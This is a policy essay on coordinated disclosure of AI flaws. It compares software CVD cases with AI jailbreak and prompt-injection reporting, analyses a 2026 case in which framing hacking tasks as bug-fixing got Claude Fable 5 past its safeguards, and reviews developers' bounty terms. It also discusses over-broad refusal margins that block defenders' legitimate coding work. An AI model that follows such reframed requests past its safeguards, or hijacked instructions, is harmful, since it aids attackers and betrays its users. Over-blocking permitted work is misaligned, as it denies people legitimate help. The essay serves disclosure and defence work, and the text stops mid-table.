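# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI systems and the competing incentives of developers, researchers, policymakers and states

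## How coordinated disclosure works and where AI systems differ

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way of handling security flaws in software. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, and waits to publish until a fix exists or an agreed time has run out. US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving such reports, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run the process, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024).

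People find flaws in AI systems too. A chatbot may leak a user's private data to a stranger, or a model trained to refuse requests for help with a weapon may comply when the request is worded a certain way. No agreed procedure exists for handling these findings. One reason is that AI companies, independent researchers, lawmakers and governments want different things from them. The other is that the software procedure was developed for products that behave more predictably than AI models do.

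### One flaw, from private report to public advisory

Sudo is a program on most Linux systems that lets an ordinary user run chosen commands with an administrator's powers. In 2025 Rich Mirch, a researcher at the security firm Stratascale, found that anyone with an account on an affected machine could use an obscure sudo option to take full control of the machine. A change to sudo in June 2023 had introduced the error.

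Mirch's timeline in *Vulnerability advisory* (2025) shows how such a case runs. On 1 April he wrote privately to Todd Miller, who maintains sudo. Two days later he asked whether the message had arrived, and Miller acknowledged it. On 8 April the flaw received an entry number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Miller had proposed a patch for another sudo flaw that Mirch reported within days, but the patch for this one took him until 9 June, and Mirch asked for news four times while he waited. On 10 June Mirch checked that the patch worked and proposed a schedule for going public. The organisations that package Linux for users got the patch on 23 June, a week ahead of everyone else, so they could have updates ready.

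On 30 June Miller posted the public advisory, *CVE-2025-32463* (2025), which described the problem and listed the affected versions. Mirch published his technical account the same day, ninety days after the first message. Security people call the agreed period of silence before publication an embargo. A warning that week from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, WA SOC's *Linux Sudo chroot Vulnerability* (2025), rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, or "critical".

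The flaw remained dangerous after publication, because a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. On 29 September the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to Airbus CERT's *Analyzing the unsafe chroot behavior of sudo CVE-2025-32463*.

The same steps can take days. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, through Meta's bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. The flaw let a stranger run code on a site's server. Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day, and by 1 December the team had a fix and was privately helping hosting companies block attacks. React (2025) announced the flaw publicly on 3 December with a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. Davidson held back the details to give people time to patch, but a working exploit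 was circulating about 30 hours after the announcement, as he recorded in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025).

### Who does what, and why the practice took this form

The standard description of the roles is CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and it has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988. In its scheme a finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it as well. The vendor made the product and prepares the fix; for sudo that was one man, Miller. Deployers have to install the fix. (With AI models the word usually means something narrower, a company that builds a product on someone else's model or hosts that model for customers, while the company that trains the model is its developer.)

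A coordinator is a third party that passes reports between everyone who has to act. Mirch did not need one because he was dealing with a single maintainer, who answered. Finders tend to bring in a coordinator when a vendor ignores them or disputes the report, or when the flaw affects many vendors. CERT/CC, itself a coordinator, describes disclosure as a process in which each participant keeps asking what to do with what they know, and who else needs to know and when, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

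Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in an old disagreement over when to make a flaw public. If a finder tells only the vendor, the vendor has little reason to hurry and its customers cannot protect themselves. If the finder publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before anyone has a defence. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to respond before the public is told. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces how these norms evolved over some 40 years. CERT/CC calls disclosure a "wicked problem" with no optimal formula, and warns that an embargo grows more likely to leak as it lengthens and as more parties join it. Someone else may also find the same flaw in the meantime.

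Coordinated disclosure relies on a shared way to identify flaws and a shared way to rate their severity. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a catalogue number, such as CVE-2025-32463 for the sudo flaw, that lets finders, vendors and customers' scanning software refer to the same flaw by the same name. MITRE, a non-profit corporation, runs the catalogue and delegates the numbering to other organisations, many of them vendors. The first numbers date from 1999. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which comes from a separate body, rates technical severity on a scale up to 10 to help people decide what to patch first.

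A flaw without a CVE number can be overlooked. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, all at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, explained why in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020). When US government rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, readers take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE numbers. Yet the CVE programme has no strict definition of a vulnerability. Something counts as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one; otherwise the numbering organisation uses its discretion.

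The recording of vulnerabilities is also under strain in ordinary software, largely because AI tools now find so many bugs. The count of new CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). In April, NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, stopped giving every entry its own severity score. It now adds details promptly only to the entries it ranks as most important (NIST, 2026). CISA has since proposed an overhaul of the CVE programme (O'Flaherty, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, 2026). If flaws in AI systems were recorded in the same way, they would join a queue that is already too long.

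### Four kinds of finding about AI systems

The word "vulnerability" covers only some of what people report about AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term, meaning a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Here, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and an incident is an event in which harm has already happened. Flaws in AI systems fall roughly into four kinds, and the software procedure suits some of them much better than others.

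Some AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software bugs in an AI product. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on several errors in how PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, turned stored data back into working objects. Such bugs don't depend on how a model behaves. Spring and colleagues found that the existing system handles them without trouble, and cite a memory error in Google's TensorFlow library that has a CVE number from 2018.

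Prompt injection is specific to AI. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model then acts against its own user. *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, several of them involving prompt injection, that could expose private information from users' memories and chat histories. These findings look familiar to a security team because they involve an attacker and a victim. Attackers can also combine prompt injection with ordinary bugs. Testers at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, combined conventional software flaws with AI agent hijacking and could take remote control of a user's ChatGPT Agent session under certain conditions. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

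In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, wording a request so that the model gets past its safeguards and produces something its developer meant it to refuse. The product may leak nothing, and any harm falls on somebody outside the conversation. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, April 2025) describes two techniques, one of which worked on services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. CERT/CC judged them low severity on their own, but worried that nearly identical wording worked on so many systems.

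The last kind needs no attacker. Cattell and colleagues describe a model that its developer declares free of demographic bias and an independent auditor has checked. Someone later discovers that it is biased against a group the auditor never examined. People in that group need to know, and the developer deserves a chance to fix the problem, so there is a case for something like coordinated disclosure. But MITRE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a biased model may not have one. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a parallel system for flaws, with its own catalogue and an independent panel to settle disputes.

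### Where the old procedure strains

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute both favour adapting coordinated disclosure to cover bypasses of AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Several features of AI models make this difficult.

An AI model's outputs vary from run to run. Mirch could retry his attack on the patched version of sudo, and its failure was more or less enough to show that the fix worked. A model may refuse a request once and grant it on the next attempt, so a finder often has to show how frequently a problem occurs, and a developer has to decide what frequency is too high. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent succeeded about half the time. Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is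 nearly useless, while a repeatable method for evading the filter is very useful. They also note that most consumer models run on the company's servers, where outsiders cannot see which version they are using, and that once the company has changed something, the original problem can no longer be reproduced.

One technique may also work on several companies' models. Software has a partial precedent in flaws in shared protocols, the rules that different products use to exchange data. Spring and colleagues explain that if there is no secure way to use a protocol, the CVE rules give the flaw a single number, and the body that designed the protocol is responsible for the repair. No such body is responsible for a weakness that separately trained models share. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems and found that companies that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by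 default. The finder therefore has to notify each company.

CERT/CC coordinated disclosure of the two jailbreaks of 2025, and its record of the case is not encouraging. It notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but the record includes a statement from only one of the seven, the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

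A third difficulty is that a fix may be partial. Security practice separates a fix, which removes the faulty code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only makes the fault harder to exploit or less damaging. CSET concluded that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only in part, and are expensive or considerably reduce performance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), are more hopeful. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. These views are compatible if a company can block the reported technique while similar ones still work. The AI Security Institute's results suggest this. In December 2025 it found that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, though protection varied between companies, as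 UKTN reported in *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). How far a jailbreak can be graded and fixed like a software bug is still in dispute.

Finally, people disagree about what counts as correct behaviour. No sudo developer would argue that an ordinary user should be able to take control of the whole machine. But DeepSeek told CERT/CC that the report described "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and the record lists the company as "not affected" by the first of the two techniques. In the same reply, DeepSeek promised to keep improving the model's protections, even though it rejected the classification that would have made this a security matter. Bias and content moderation are harder still, because an outsider often cannot tell whether one bad decision breaks a company's rules or is an error the company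 already expects. A company that wants to dismiss a sound report can therefore answer that the system is performing within its normal limits.

### A jailbreak that works on four models

Suppose a researcher working alone finds a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. It works on four models from four developers. Three of the models are closed, so their developers control the only copies and can change them at any time. The fourth is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters. Many people already have, and the developer cannot recall or update their copies. The researcher must decide whom to tell.

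Reporting to the three closed developers is closest to what Mirch did, but it requires three separate reports, possibly under different terms, to companies that may act at different speeds. If one company blocks the technique and discusses it publicly, the others' users are exposed. The open-weight developer can use a report to improve its next release, but it can't fix the copies already in circulation. Companies that host the model for customers could add their own filters if told about the technique, but the researcher may not know who all those companies are. CERT/CC could pass on the reports, though recipients might not reply, and a government institute might want to be told before the public is.

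*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs", and notes that with capable open-weight models, the affected systems include modified versions that nobody controls. The companies behind the three closed models can deploy defences before the researcher publishes the technique. But publication would also give a working method to everyone who has a copy of the fourth, open-weight model, whether next month or in five years. Telling no one would leave all four models vulnerable until someone else finds the technique.

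## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. Their report reached Anthropic, the White House and an outside security expert within days, and led the US government to issue an order that took the model offline worldwide. Nobody disputed that the model had done roughly what the researchers described, but the parties disagreed about whether it mattered and what Anthropic should have done.

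### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets companies use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Anthropic had been saying since April that models of this class were too dangerous to release without such protection. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

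Amazon was an unusual finder because it was an investor in Anthropic and also develops competing AI models. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, GeekWire reported. It also supplied much of Anthropic's computing power, offered Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers, and belonged to Glasswing. A scandal at Anthropic could have hurt Amazon's investment and might have helped its own models, but none of the reporting shows that either interest influenced Amazon's actions.

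On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the finding. Accounts differ on what prompted him. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Jassy mentioned it during a scheduled call with the White House on another subject, and that officials urged him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. But Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cited a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was answering a government request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

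On Friday 12 June, senior officials met and then contacted Anthropic around midday. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology as exporting it, even inside the United States, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

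Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that access to Fable began returning on 1 July. The public had been able to use Fable for less than four days before losing access for almost three weeks.

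### What the researchers reported

The Amazon researchers got Fable to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, to review the report. She explained in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source programs with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary bug-fixing. They then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test the repairs. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could in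 principle use the same process to locate vulnerabilities, because a model has to find a vulnerability in order to repair it.

Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs, but nothing close to dangerous information. These findings fall far short of an automated cyberattack. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

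If those tests are right, an attacker gained nothing from the examples in the report. The bypass could still have been harmful, because the tests covered only the bugs the researchers used. The government worried about what a more determined person could get out of the strongest model available by similar means. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company was assessing its own product. Its first account was also milder than its later one. On 12 June it wrote of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the exploit code, which it included in its account of 30 June.

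### The rival accounts

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, publicly gave the administration's version the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the barrier between the consumer product and the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who described Anthropic's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". An official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging.

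Officials had a reasonable argument. Anthropic had warned that Mythos-class models could do great damage in the wrong hands, and officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. They had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", though the official who said so did not describe what the agency had concluded. If a company believes its product is that dangerous, and one of its largest investors shows that a safeguard has failed, it seems fair to expect the company to pause before it argues about severity.

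The administration also had older grievances. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on a government-approved list, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had reached Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause, which makes it harder to treat the government's response as a judgement on the jailbreak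 alone.

According to Anthropic, the government demanded the withdrawal of a product with hundreds of millions of users but supplied almost no evidence. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The letter contained no specifics either. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow, that no developer can yet make a model immune to narrow bypasses, and that recalling models by this standard would stop every company from releasing new ones. It also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, although a person close to the company said only that the government had not objected.

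The complaint about missing evidence is only partly convincing. Anthropic wrote that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence", but in the same statement it said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. So it could examine the finding, even if it was guessing about the government's reasons.

The two accounts of Friday afternoon also conflict less than they appear to. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, and Lutnick's letter came almost three hours after that. Officials could remember those hours as pleading, and Anthropic as an ultimatum. Anthropic's side denies that it refused to resolve the issue, but nothing in either account suggests that Amodei offered to suspend Fable while the two sides examined the evidence.

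Moussouris went further than Anthropic. She co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In her view, the researchers had asked for and received the kind of help that software defenders need every day, and had not bypassed anything. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing software. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

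She is clearly an expert, but Anthropic chose her as its reviewer, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so the letter is better evidence of what security professionals thought about such models in general than of what Amazon had found. Her involvement also did not help Anthropic politically. An administration source complained to Axios that she was a "radical Democrat".

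Anthropic's description of its safeguards helps explain why Moussouris and the company differed. It sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Fable's margin was the widest it had ever used. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique got the model to answer requests within that margin, but not the dangerous ones. This was a flaw in the broad sense, because the model did what Anthropic had meant to block. Moussouris objects to the policy itself, because she thinks the model should never have refused this kind of work.

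### When Anthropic received the report

The administration's charge that Anthropic dismissed the finding depends heavily on how long the company had known about it, which the public record doesn't settle. Herrera and Nolan wrote on 18 June that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before Jassy's calls, but they gave no date and did not say whether Anthropic got the full paper, a summary or a phone call. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* also says Amazon went to Anthropic first, but qualifies this with "reportedly". Kahn wrote on 15 June that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic.

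Anthropic did not disclose in either of its public statements when it received the report or who supplied it. Moussouris wrote that nobody expected the order, which suggests that she already had the paper when the order came, but Axios placed her involvement after the shutdown. The Atlantic called the document "the White House's report", which leaves open whether Anthropic's copy came from Amazon or from officials.

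Anthropic had at most about three days to respond, less than even the React team needed for its emergency fix. Amazon's researchers were testing the released model, which came out on 9 June, and Anthropic had reviewed a report by the evening of 12 June. The administration's complaint is stronger if Anthropic had the full paper before Jassy called, because it then had some chance to act. If it learned the details only on Friday, it was being asked to withdraw a product because of findings it had barely read.

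### The fix and its cost

Anthropic's remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and blocks those that look risky. Anthropic reported that it stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

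As a side effect, the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable's filters were almost certainly already the strictest on any leading model before this change. After the relaunch, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and waste computing power.

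The 99% figure applies to one technique and is weak evidence about variations on it. The classifier is a mitigation, not a fix, because the underlying model can still do the work. Moussouris was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the behaviour, but she was right that blocking it would hinder people repairing software. Whether that trade was good depends on how dangerous the original finding was, and according to Anthropic it involved only routine defensive work. Anthropic seems to have added the classifier more to get the controls lifted than for technical reasons.

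Alongside the fix, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also said it was opening a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks and joining the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June.

Compared with the disclosure of the sudo flaw, several steps were missing or contested:

- Amazon apparently told the developer privately, but neither company has given the date or form of that report, or said whether Anthropic acknowledged it.
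- There is no sign that Amazon and Anthropic agreed how long Anthropic would have before anyone else heard. The only deadline on record is the 90 minutes that Anthropic says the government set.
- No coordinator stood between the parties, and they had no common scale for severity. Anthropic, the government and Moussouris each judged the finding by their own standard.
- Anthropic publicly named other companies' models that could do the same work. None of the accounts mentions anyone notifying those companies first.
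- The embargo, if there was one, did not hold. Moussouris had described the technique publicly by 15 June, about two weeks before Anthropic announced the classifier. Fable was offline by then, so this exposed little.
- The developer wrote the public account of the flaw and its repair, while Amazon, the finder, declined in June to discuss what it had told the government.

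## Why developers want findings reported to them in confidence

Anthropic had at most about three days with the Fable 5 report before the US government acted on it. AI developers would much rather hear of a flaw privately and have time to deal with it before anyone else finds out. Their public case for this is fairly strong, and even critics accept parts of it. But developers also have private reasons to prefer silence, and some of their disclosure terms are stricter than the public case justifies.

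### The public case for confidentiality

A reader can often use a jailbreak at once from a full description, whereas turning the description of a software bug into an attack tends to take some skill. In its policy on CVE numbers, OpenAI (2025) argues that keeping a vulnerability private until the company has a fix or a good enough mitigation helps protect users. OpenAI also promises to keep the report confidential, except for sharing it with relevant partners. The policy doesn't cover jailbreaks, but the argument applies to them at least as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want the companies to loosen their terms, agree that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media before a fix would help people looking for dangerous information.

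Anthropic built the same idea into the draft severity scale that it published after the Fable 5 shutdown. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A public technique gets the full score for ease of access, while a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

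That makes sense as a measure of current danger, but it is a worse guide to how urgently the developer should act, because someone less trustworthy may soon find the same technique. It also means that a finding may be graded lower if the finder keeps it confidential.

Developers also argue that only they can properly check a report and test a fix. Brown and Jaycox (2024), writing from inside Google in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, report that staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a bad behaviour even from a well-written report with a video of it. Closely related models respond differently, and further training can make a problem disappear and come back. Even under identical conditions, a behaviour might appear only once in a hundred attempts, so staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or they need to keep trying.

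An outsider is in an even worse position, because the developer knows which version and which filters were running and can measure how many harmless requests a new filter would block. This is a good reason to tell the developer about a finding, but a much weaker reason to tell nobody else, since companies that host the model and rivals whose models have the same weakness have their own systems to test.

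Finally, developers say that many reports describe the product working as designed. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which often comes with a useful feature. Google would keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. OpenAI wrote in an earlier version of its security bounty rules that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asked people to send them through a separate form.

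Google also had practical reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its AI rewards in 2023. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. It doubted that anyone could ever block them all. Brown and Jaycox still wrote that jailbreaks do real harm, and they planned grants for researchers to study them.

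These objections explain why a company might not want to pay for jailbreaks, but they are hard to reconcile with the argument for confidentiality. If a jailbreak is dangerous enough to keep secret, the developer needs to give its finder a way to report it and a reason to delay publishing. A finder whose report is out of scope loses no reward by publishing.

### What the main developers offer

OpenAI runs three bounties, with the largest rewards for ordinary security flaws. In November 2026 the company more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). In March it had added a public bounty on safety, for abuse that doesn't count as a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). This covers, for example, prompt injection that makes a user's AI agent leak private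 information, if the attack works at least half the time. To earn the top reward, a finder must also recommend a fix, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

That programme does not cover jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) set up an ongoing private bounty for the jailbreaks it fears most, limited to biological risks. The bounty grew out of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which challenged vetted testers to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions.

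Anthropic has three programmes as well. Its security bounty covers infrastructure and code. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats. The newest takes reports of jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5.

In 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate reward programme, partly to make scope and rewards clearer, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, but attacks that change a victim's data or steal a model's parameters are in scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google seems to define scope by the result, so a prompt injection that altered someone's account should qualify, even though a prompt injection alone would not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top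 Reward* gives a higher maximum than SecurityWeek, probably because it includes bonuses.

| Programme | What it covers | Who may take part | Highest reward | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Ordinary vulnerabilities | Anyone | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | After a fix, on a schedule agreed with OpenAI |
| OpenAI safety | Agent hijacking and other abuse, but not jailbreaks | Anyone | $7,500 | Same rules as the security bounty |
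| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement applies |
| Anthropic security | Infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks | Anyone | Varies with the flaw | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
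| Anthropic cyber jailbreak | Jailbreaks of Fable 5's hacking safeguards | Anyone | None | Once Anthropic and the finder agree the timing |
| Google AI | Attacks on users' data and accounts and on Google's models, but not jailbreaks | Anyone | $20,000, or $30,000 by the higher account | After reasonable notice to Google |

In all of these programmes, the company grades the finding. Google uses a single reward panel, OpenAI keeps discretion over reward amounts, and Anthropic scores biology jailbreaks against an internal rubric.

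OpenAI's rewards suggest that it takes some jailbreaks seriously. It pays $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, while most critical security flaws have a base reward of up to $30,000. But it has no paid programme for the many jailbreaks that may be serious but don't concern biology.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) classes Microsoft and Meta among nine companies that actively encourage reports of AI flaws. Microsoft has a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems, and it updated its AI terms more often than any other company in the study, mostly to refine how it sets rewards. Meta lists factors that reduce a payment, such as a flaw giving only limited internal access. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that Meta excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes them and directs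 reports about its models to an email address instead.

### Two sets of terms at one company

Comparing Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes shows how much confidentiality a developer needs. Testers in the biology programme get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current filters, and a set of harmful questions to try. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which lets them say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but not reveal any jailbreak outside it without consent, "even resolved ones". They must also keep the test questions, the design of the filters and the names of other testers secret. Anthropic may store, use and publish what they submit indefinitely.

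Some of these rules are easy to defend. Test questions would soon stop working as a test if they were published, and details of the filters would help people get past them. Anthropic (2025) said it was limiting entry to an earlier round so that it could give testers timely feedback, and those testers were working on filters that weren't yet available to the public. The current programme covers systems already in use, so other people now have an interest in what the testers find.

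The cyber programme has almost the opposite terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic does not pay finders. They may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and the terms explicitly allow them to tell other developers whose models are affected.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic, which badly needed to show after the Fable 5 shutdown that it could handle the next cyber jailbreak. The timing supports them, but there is a more principled explanation. Anthropic argues that responsible public disclosure in cybersecurity helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to repair. Biology has no equivalent of a patch that people can install the same week, so a published answer about a dangerous pathogen stays dangerous.

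This is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret. It is less convincing for the jailbreak itself once Anthropic has blocked it, unless close variations still work. And it doesn't justify keeping the technique from another developer whose model is still exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a tester could warn that developer. The wording looks worse than unclear to me-

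 it bars testers from revealing any jailbreak outside the programme without consent, which would include telling a rival. In ordinary security Anthropic takes the reverse position. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* leaves researchers free to report similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services and promises never to restrict them.

Developers can pay for a finding without requiring lasting silence. Brown and Jaycox sum up Google's attitude as "we buy bugs, not silence". To qualify for a reward, finders must give Google time to fix the flaw, but Google does not try to control what they publish afterwards.

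People outside Anthropic's biology programme have some way to reach the company, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that these people have nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak. Anthropic's security policy of May 2026 gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks, though the company pays no bounty for them under that policy. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also offered a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats.

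### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh looked well beyond the largest developers, taking 264 companies from the product lists of the market analyst Gartner. They checked bounty platforms, standard security files and web search results for each company's disclosure policy. They found 168 policies or contact notices and analysed in detail the 48 that mentioned AI flaws. They also compared archived versions to see how the policies had changed up to August 2025.

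Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks. About half of the companies that provide AI models mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

The policies that mention AI differ sharply by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
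|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
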